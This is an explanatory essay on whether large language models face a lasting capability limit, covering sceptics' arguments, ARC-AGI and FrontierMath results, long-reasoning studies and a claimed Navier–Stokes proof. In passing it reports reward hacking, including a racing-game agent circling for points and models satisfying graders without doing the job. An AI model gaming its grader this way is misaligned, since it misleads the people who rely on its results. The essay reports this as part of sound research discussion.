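In 2023, Byrnes used the label "LLM plateau-ist" for people, including himself, who thought that large language models (LLMs) would level off before they could radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stood by his argument but regretted the word "plateau".

In the note, Byrnes compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023). Chess engines show no sign of levelling off, but they aren't going to take over the world. Byrnes says he should have described a school of thought which holds that language models will always be bad at certain things, and that they can never transform the world without being good at them. This school makes no prediction about whether the models will keep improving at other things. He says the word "plateau"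 could be defended in one sense, because a chess engine would level off at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. But on balance he thinks the word was a poor choice that came from sloppy thinking.

Byrnes's claim is about a missing ability, so neither falling loss nor rising benchmark scores can refute it. The score on his mixed test also depends on who chooses the questions. If 90% of them were chess puzzles, the engine could climb to 90% before levelling off, and if all of them were, its progress would look unlimited. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, so an average of many benchmarks could keep rising while models made no progress on work that is hard to mark.

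The analogy shows only that a permanent gap is possible. Every version of Stockfish has been better than the last at chess, but at nothing else. Language models have gained abilities in many fields from one generation to the next, including some their developers hadn't aimed for, so their record gives less reason to expect a permanent gap. The note doesn't list the abilities that Byrnes expects to stay missing, but his other writing gives a clearer idea of them.

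### Can training produce what nobody understands?

Sutton addressed the part of the argument about understanding in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He found that over 70 years of AI research, people repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Transformer describes an earlier case. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to explain that expertise.

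If Sutton is right, not understanding F is not a great handicap, and trying to design F by hand could even slow developers down. But "The Bitter Lesson" recommends search and learning in general, and next-token prediction is only one kind of learning. Sutton favours systems that learn from their own experience. Byrnes, LeCun and Silver could agree with the essay and still think that language models learn in the wrong way.

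Evolution is a similar case. Natural selection produced every human faculty without a designer who understood how it worked, so F can arise that way too. The comparison is limited because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and selected animals for how well they acted in the world, whereas pretraining optimizes a model to predict text. But evolution started from nothing, while a language model has the advantage of learning from text written by people who already had F, and that text carries traces of it.

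A reader suggested to Ruthenis that many small improvements to language models could add up to AGI, as small changes do in evolution. He replied that small steps can lead to a fundamental change only in a continuous search, where every stage between one design and the next is useful. Evolution can search this way because tiny changes in DNA can turn one organism into another. Training can too, because each step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Human invention mostly can't. For example, people didn't invent the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages.

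Ruthenis meant this as an objection to the idea that researchers could tinker their way to AGI. But he grants that training can reach fundamental change in small steps, which leaves him no general reason to think it can't find F. He would need to show that the network can't represent F, or that no path of falling loss leads to it.

In his essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", published in 2020 after GPT-3 came out, Gwern Branwen gave a reason to think that such a path exists. A model learning to predict text first picks up which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts. Each of these lowers the loss, but only up to a point. After that, the model can improve only by learning whatever else makes text predictable, including the logic of an argument and the motives of a character. Gwern argued that the last small reductions in loss would demand the most intelligence. On his hypothesis,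 developers who had found a design that scales well would only need to keep enlarging it, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour would emerge as the easiest way to predict the data.

In 2023, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out who did it.

Suppose a language model is predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel with eight suspects. If it has no clue, it gives each suspect a probability of one in eight, and its loss on the name is 3 bits. If it follows the plot and gives the right name a probability of 90%, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. Training therefore rewards the reasoning, but only slightly. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the improvement lowers the average loss by less than 0.00003 bits per token, and a simple rule such as picking the least suspicious character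 might achieve much of that reduction.

Experiments on small models support both sides. In 2022, researchers trained an early type of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. Transformer reports that the model's internal activity came to represent the board, and that the model used this to play. It had acquired a small world model that nobody had designed. A later study trained models on turn-by-turn driving directions through New York. They learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes and physical impossibilities.

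The difference may come from the tasks. Othello moves are hard to predict without keeping track of the pieces, but most trips through New York follow common routes, so a model can predict the next turn without an accurate map. This fits Gwern's hypothesis where a model needs the faculty to reach a low loss, but counts against it where a shortcut is enough.

### Training yields only what data and objective reward

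Sceptics can therefore accept that nobody needs to understand F and still defend step 4. Training improves whatever the data and the objective favour, and they can argue that this doesn't include F.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes this case in detail for one ability, which is to keep learning. His example is a deep Q network, a program that learns to play video games through reinforcement learning. It starts by playing Breakout at random. Each result changes its parameters, or weights, and after a million rounds it plays well.

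Suppose somebody records this process and trains a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to predict each next move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes agrees that it may be good at imitating the program as it was at some stage, but he doesn't think it can imitate the improvement. The original program got better because its weights changed a million times in a specially designed way. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only temporary activity inside the network, while its own weights stayed fixed.

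An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would discover the Q network's learning algorithm and run it, but this would take an impossible amount of computing power. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. Byrnes says letting it reason at length before each move doesn't change this. He applies the same argument to imitating people. A language model may be good at imitating someone before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

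This is a much better argument than a general appeal to the mysteries of the mind, because it identifies a mechanism and gives a reason why more text wouldn't help. But it covers only imitation with frozen weights, and a company could try to get round the problem by updating the weights after release. Byrnes says outright that his argument doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence. He also accepts that a model can imitate a few learning steps within a single conversation, and the evidence on how far this extends is unsettled. A 2022 paper on "algorithm distillation" reported that transformers trained on the learning histories of other programs could improve at new tasks with their weights frozen, though Byrnes is reluctant to take that result at face value.

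Reinforcement learning already takes models beyond imitation, since they can find solutions that no person wrote down. But it needs a grader, and the model learns whatever the grader rewards. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained programs to steer boats in a racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The boats circled to collect points and didn't finish the race. Ruthenis predicted that training of this kind wouldn't generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. He doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, his other predictions might no longer hold.

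In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes. Nobody had solved it before, so the solution can't have been in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's view that models can solve only problems they have seen and their immediate neighbours, unless "neighbours" is defined very broadly. He also says that people don't know well which solutions are in the training data. That may be true, but a sceptic could then reclassify almost any success as a near neighbour of something in the data.

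Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, defends a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what the training text contained. He accepts that AI companies can teach a model almost any specific task that has a clear measure of success. He considers mathematics the best possible case for this. A theorem's statement is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have checked for decades, and a program called Lean can verify a proof with very little risk of accepting an invalid one.

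For most work, somebody would still have to write down exactly what counts as success, and few experts in any field know how to do that. Kruer says a typical processor project already has about three times as many specification and validation engineers as design engineers. He argues that where the specification is loose, even a small change to a familiar task can make a model fail outright or satisfy the grader without doing the job.

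This explains how a model could solve a famous open problem and still need close supervision at an office task. But the argument is about the cost and difficulty of grading, so it supports a weaker conclusion than step 4. If better graders let models learn a new kind of work, then the models didn't lack the capacity for it. Progress would be slow and uneven in fields where work is hard to grade, but it wouldn't have to stop.

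### Would the need for a new method delay AGI?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if language models can't become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is too far off to worry about. He is responding to people who take comfort in the idea that AGI must wait for a new method, or "paradigm".

Alexander asks how much of the present approach a new method would replace. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, in which neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and transformers from 2017. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Sceptics such as LeCun think the field went wrong at the transformer, which is a recent branch. On that view, AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer. If language models have deeper faults, it might need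 one as large as deep learning.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One common way to write this is:

chance of waiting more than s further years = t / (t + s)

Nine years passed between the transformer and 2026, so there is an even chance that the next advance of that size will take more than nine further years. The chance that it will take more than three is 9/(9 + 3), or three quarters, which leaves a one-in-four chance that it will come within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the elapsed time is 16 years, so there is a one-in-four chance of another within about five years. Alexander thinks the waits will be shorter, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself will increasingly help them.

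He also argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on something else while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, in his view, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had, then carry on scaling from where language models had left off. The data centres would already exist, so nobody would have to repeat the years of growth between the first transformer and ChatGPT.

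Alexander successfully rebuts the assumption that anything needing a new method is many decades away. His numbers deserve less weight, because each estimate rests on a single waiting time, and his own figures imply a 75% chance that the wait will be longer than three to five years. Lindy's Law also estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, and that advance may not be the one that supplies F.

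The idea that companies could quickly find a replacement among existing proposals is speculative too. Byrnes argued in 2023 that ideas don't appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an influential method for reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes saw no obvious reason why nobody had published it in 1962. Ruthenis thinks major advances usually come from outside the leading technology, as cars did when they replaced horses. But companies are already looking for alternatives. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs, according to the publication Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

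Neither Byrnes nor Ruthenis takes the comfort that Alexander criticizes. Ruthenis thinks few major insights remain and that whoever finds them will put everyone in danger. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale or much less would probably be plenty for an AI that transforms the world. If so, a new method might not need a long period of scaling.

### What could prove each version wrong?

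Each version implies that we will never observe a certain result unless developers add something new. The tests in the table follow from what the sceptics have said, though not all of the sceptics have proposed them in this form.

| Whose version | What language models supposedly lack | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Reliable handling of symbols | A model learns a new rule and applies it without error to much longer and stranger inputs than it has seen, with no calculator or other program to help |
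| LeCun | A world model | A model that learned mainly from text plans unfamiliar physical tasks and adjusts correctly when conditions change |
| Byrnes | Open-ended learning | Copies of a language model, cut off from the outside world and with their weights frozen, build up a new field of knowledge over a long period |
| Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | A model learns an unfamiliar skill from about as many examples as a person needs, and uses it equally well in new settings |
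| Ruthenis | Agency beyond checkable tasks | A model finishes long, messy projects that no program can grade, without a person steering it |
| Kruer | Competence without exact specifications | Models do routine professional work from ordinary instructions with little supervision |

Sutskever's version is the easiest to test, because researchers can count examples if they can find a skill truly absent from the training data. Byrnes's version is the hardest to test. In his thought experiment, a group of human geniuses in a sealed data centre spends the equivalent of 100 years in a virtual world and comes out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Nobody will run that test on a language model soon, but researchers could try a smaller one, such as giving a frozen model a textbook for an invented science and checking whether it can criticise and extend it. Byrnes expects the model to fail.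 Kruer suggests watching the job market instead. Software companies still hire weak engineers who would score far below the models on popular benchmarks, which would be odd if the models could do the work alone.

Such tests are useful only if people accept the results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who respond to each new achievement by saying that no one ever doubted AI could do it, then name another that would change their minds. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI began solving the Clay Institute's prize problems.

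The complaint is fair against anyone who revises the test after seeing the result, but less fair against Ruthenis, who stated his exception for mathematics in advance. Solving one prize problem doesn't mean mathematics is solved, but he had expected long reasoning to fall short there, so by his own standard he should be less confident about the rest after Navier–Stokes.

Even a clear success may not settle who was right, because language models are changing. Marcus can say a model that writes programs to do arithmetic, or checks its proofs in Lean, is the kind of hybrid he asked for. If a company lets a language model keep updating its weights and the model starts to learn as people do, Byrnes could credit the new learning algorithm. That success would refute the conclusion that progress must stop, but not his claim about imitation.

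## Which abilities said to be out of reach did models gain?

Critics expected language models to fail at puzzles unlike anything in their training data, at long chains of exact reasoning, and at original mathematics. By December 2026 the best models could solve such puzzles and do original mathematics. The evidence on long chains of reasoning is mixed, but it no longer suggests a fixed limit.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

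In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and published a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

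Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains why the foundation thought larger models wouldn't be enough. In the foundation's view, a base model can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, so it can't solve a new kind of task, even an easy one. For years the scores fitted this view. Enlarging base models barely helped, and the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

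Scores rose once systems could adapt while working on a puzzle. In the 2024 contest, test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the puzzle's examples, reached 53.5%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then also did well. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The 2025 contest winner scored 24% on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

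Some of this improvement probably came from training on similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although its prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the training data. It suspects that companies, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had little need to adapt to new ones.

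ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes that kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal by experimenting, then apply what they learn through several increasingly difficult levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

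The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human figure comes from people who completed the level, and credit for beating that figure is capped. Thinking does not lower the score, but a model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

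When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading language model scored above 0.5%. The scoring formula makes this look slightly worse than it was, since a model that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many moves as a human, would score about 0.3%. But the recordings also showed that models misunderstood some games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 treating one game as Breakout when it was about combining keys. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game despite misinterpreting clicks as teleporting its character. It made the same mistake in the second level and never recovered.

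In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one near-perfect set of runs, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model kept compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they had grasped the rules. It had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they began to finish the games.

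OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above average human performance. People are still far cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

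### One model, two scores

OpenAI's launch post compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models played under different conditions. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, the one used for Sol's 7.8%.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier turns. A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the visible reply, in which the model can leave itself notes. When Sol played, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again at every turn, and gradually lost access to its early moves.

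The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI sells to any developer. One retains the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a long session instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither gives the model hints about the games. OpenAI found that the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote a sixth as much.

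| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should cope with these conditions. OpenAI replies that the harness removes something its models rely on in both training and use. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher score seems fair for judging whether language models can learn an unfamiliar game, since people taking the test could also remember their earlier thinking.

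The ARC Prize Foundation tried a harness built for particular games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% mainly measures how well the people who wrote the harness understood the game.

Brockman told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes until the player moves. Work outside games often has none of these features.

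### Long chains of exact reasoning

Another common objection was that a language model can't follow a procedure for many steps without making a mistake. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. It broke each task into a graph of small steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, for an answer of 343. Larger numbers need more steps, and each step depends on those before it.

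GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. To test whether the problem was a lack of training examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. GPT-3 became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step didn't solve this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

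Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of a calculation to fragments they had seen in training, rather than learning to multiply. The partly correct answers supported this. The models got the last digit of a product right, which they could learn to do without the rest of the calculation because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues also argued that models would fail on long problems whatever they had learned, because errors compound. As with long programs, if the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of getting all n steps right is only pⁿ.

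Two years later, a team at Apple raised the same worry about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested them on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom.

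The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to solve such problems.

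Critics quickly found faults in the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to making models list every move. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, and the token limit left fewer than two tokens for each. The same generation of models nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program that would print the moves, using under 5,000 tokens.

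The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and writing it mostly shows that a model remembers the method. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether a model could carry out the method. A token limit also can't explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would easily have fit within it.

Compounding errors explain those failures better. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves the puzzle 90% of the time with a given number of disks would solve it 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further disks are added. On a chart this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

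*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on the Tower of Hanoi and on the list problem from *Faith and Fate*. The experimenters relabelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions wouldn't work, and gave the models an exact rule for each move. At move 12, for example, a model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds the last 1 in the third place from the right, and moves the third-smallest disk. As the problems got longer, accuracy fell along the curve that small random errors would produce. This is evidence against a breakdown in reasoning, but the models still made the errors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports sharp collapses across nine kinds of puzzle.

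If random slips are the problem, ordinary methods can reduce them. *LEAD* (2026) describes showing the model only the current position and requesting a single move, so that old working can't confuse it. Another method is to repeat each step and take the most common answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of getting 196 steps in a row right. If it makes five independent attempts at every step and goes with the majority, the chance rises to about 80%.

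*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repetition in this way for arithmetic. It had a model carry out MD5, a procedure that scrambles a file into a short code, through a 196-step sequence of tool calls in which each call depended on earlier results. One wrong bit at any step would normally make the final code wrong, so a model is unlikely to pass the test by guessing.

These later studies changed the tasks, so they don't allow a simple before-and-after comparison like the one for ARC-AGI. But they undermine the claim that pⁿ is a barrier to language models as such. It is a barrier to any system that makes mistakes and can't catch them, including a person doing long multiplication without checking. *Faith and Fate* remains good evidence that fine-tuning GPT-3 didn't teach it a general method for multiplication. Dziri and colleagues also suggested that models of this type may be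 inherently limited, and that suggestion has held up less well.

### Original mathematics

Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and many mathematicians were also cautious. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, an even harder set of research-level problems.

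OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with other companies' models is less certain. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed its figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% after publication.

Even so, a FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knows. A stricter test of originality is a problem that nobody has solved. The Navier–Stokes problem is the most famous one that AI agents have settled largely by themselves. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

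∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly friction resists the flow) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The final condition means the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

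Friction tends to smooth a flow out, while the term (u·∇)u lets the flow carry itself along and grow sharper. Conservation of energy doesn't determine which effect is stronger. A copy of a flow that is half as wide and twice as fast still obeys the equations, with the force adjusted to match, but everything in it happens four times as quickly. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the copy has 1/8 × 4 = half the energy. A flow that kept turning into smaller, faster copies of itself would therefore never run out of energy. If the first stage took one second, the whole sequence would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed would be infinite.

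This calculation shows only that energy doesn't rule out blow-up. Someone still has to find a flow that blows up. The official problem allows an outside force, which helps, but the force has to stay smooth throughout. This is difficult because if you choose a velocity that becomes infinite and work backwards to the force required, that force usually becomes infinite too.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a force exists. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of continuous work if all of them ran the whole time. A computer has checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the model that wrote it.

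It is less clear who had the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an extremely hard proof but didn't invent its central method. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao (November 2026) described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...".

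In other results, people and models divided the work differently. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and said he had found it by working with Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

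### What produced the gains

Larger pretraining runs don't seem to have been the main cause of the ARC-AGI gains. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning. GPT-5.5, which Brockman had called a new pretraining run, scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 of GPT-3's count, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the 2025 winner's score on the private puzzles, although the two sets of puzzles aren't strictly comparable.

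The harness made a large difference to ARC-AGI-3 scores, but most of the improvement must have come from how OpenAI trained Astra. Even with memory features switched on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder private ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Longer reasoning during the test mattered little once the model could remember. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its private reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the highest, so scores didn't rise steadily with more reasoning. Most likely, Astra had already learned through reinforcement learning how to explore and keep useful notes, and extra thinking mostly made up for lost memory. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm this. It's also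 unknown how much the leading companies trained their models on similar games in the six months after the test came out.

Contest entries suggest that many smaller improvements can add up to a similar result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) fitted a compressed open model onto a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model's parameters didn't change in response to the games. It tested ideas about the rules and saved what it learned, including the ideas it had rejected, in files it could read later. Frieder credits many choices in design, inference and training, none decisive on its own.

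In mathematics, the gain came from models good enough to make progress on a problem, a lot of inference compute, and a reliable way to check the result. If 10,000 agents attempt a proof, only one needs to succeed, because a proof checker can identify the valid proof. The long MD5 calculations used a weaker form of the same principle, with results checked by repetition instead of proof.

### Which arguments survive

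Models learned to explore unfamiliar games and find proofs without anyone first explaining how people do these things. This refutes the simplest version of the argument from missing understanding, that people can't build an ability they can't explain. The results are also evidence against Ruthenis's view, at least in mathematics, and against the stronger readings of *Faith and Fate*.

Chollet's claim about base models has held up better. He expected that pretraining alone would not be enough, and systems passed his tests only after developers added reasoning, adaptation during the test, or both. This is evidence against the view that bigger pretraining runs would be sufficient, but language models still gained the ability.

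Sutskever's claim that models need far more examples than people is harder to defend in its general form now that Astra has learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the median person. But Astra had already had an enormous amount of training, and there is much less to learn in a small grid with fixed rules than in a new job. LeCun could similarly object that although Astra built accurate world models from text, the worlds were simple enough to describe in a few lines of shorthand.

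Marcus can point out that Astra succeeded by inventing symbols and rules, which is close to what he said such systems needed, though its developers didn't build them in by hand. These results don't answer Kruer's objection, since a game has a winning state and a proof either passes the checker or doesn't. They don't answer Byrnes's either, because the models learned each game within a single session, using notes and memory, and started the next game without those notes or that memory.

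The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as still well out of reach. The Navier–Stokes proof came less than six months later, and the dispute over its central method is partly about whether that is still true. The foundation is now designing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, around tasks that require a new idea instead of a skilful use of known ones.

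## What can GPT-6-generation models still not do?

People who still expect to find an ability that language models lack now point mainly to two weaknesses. Models don't learn anything lasting from the work they do, and they do much worse when nobody has defined success. Both weaknesses were easy to find in late 2026. They would be evidence of a wall if they stayed the same while other scores rose, rather than shrinking with each release as a lag would.

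### Why models don't learn on the job

Companies normally stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it. After that, anything a user teaches the model lasts only while it stays in the context, the text the model can take into account when it answers. If a user corrects a mistake in one conversation, the model may well repeat it in the next, unless software saved the correction and put it back into the context.

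A company could keep training the model on its conversations, but this would be risky. Millions of people use the same weights, so anything the model learned from one customer would reach all the others, including private information and deliberate falsehoods. Separate weights for each customer would avoid this but cost more to store and run. Safety testing would also get harder, because the results apply only to the weights the company tested.

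There is also a technical problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. The same weights store all the model's other knowledge, and nothing in the new examples penalises damage to that knowledge. A model trained for a week on one law firm's contracts might get better at contracts but worse at chemistry. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in older examples, but then they have to repeat part of the original training whenever they train the model on something new.

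### How far notes can replace learning

A harness's notes and summaries are a partial substitute, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. A correction in a notes file takes effect immediately, and a person can read or delete it.

But notes take up space. If a job produces 50,000 tokens of messages, documents and results a day, a context of a million tokens would be full after 20 working days, and the harness would then have to summarise or leave things out. Notes also omit anything the model didn't detect or couldn't put into words.

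In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test of learning from experience called EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over. At first they learned very little. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons from each game, but they were no better after 30 attempts, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

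Yingying Guo and four colleagues compared people with AI agents in a similar way. Fukai (2026) reports in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest of their study, that 32 students played 709 matches across three competitive games. Most students shifted from choosing the largest immediate gain to planning further ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on the measure for their game. Four types of agent designed to improve themselves made only brief, patchy gains. Guo and colleagues found that the agents reflected on their play but couldn't turn those reflections into reusable changes.

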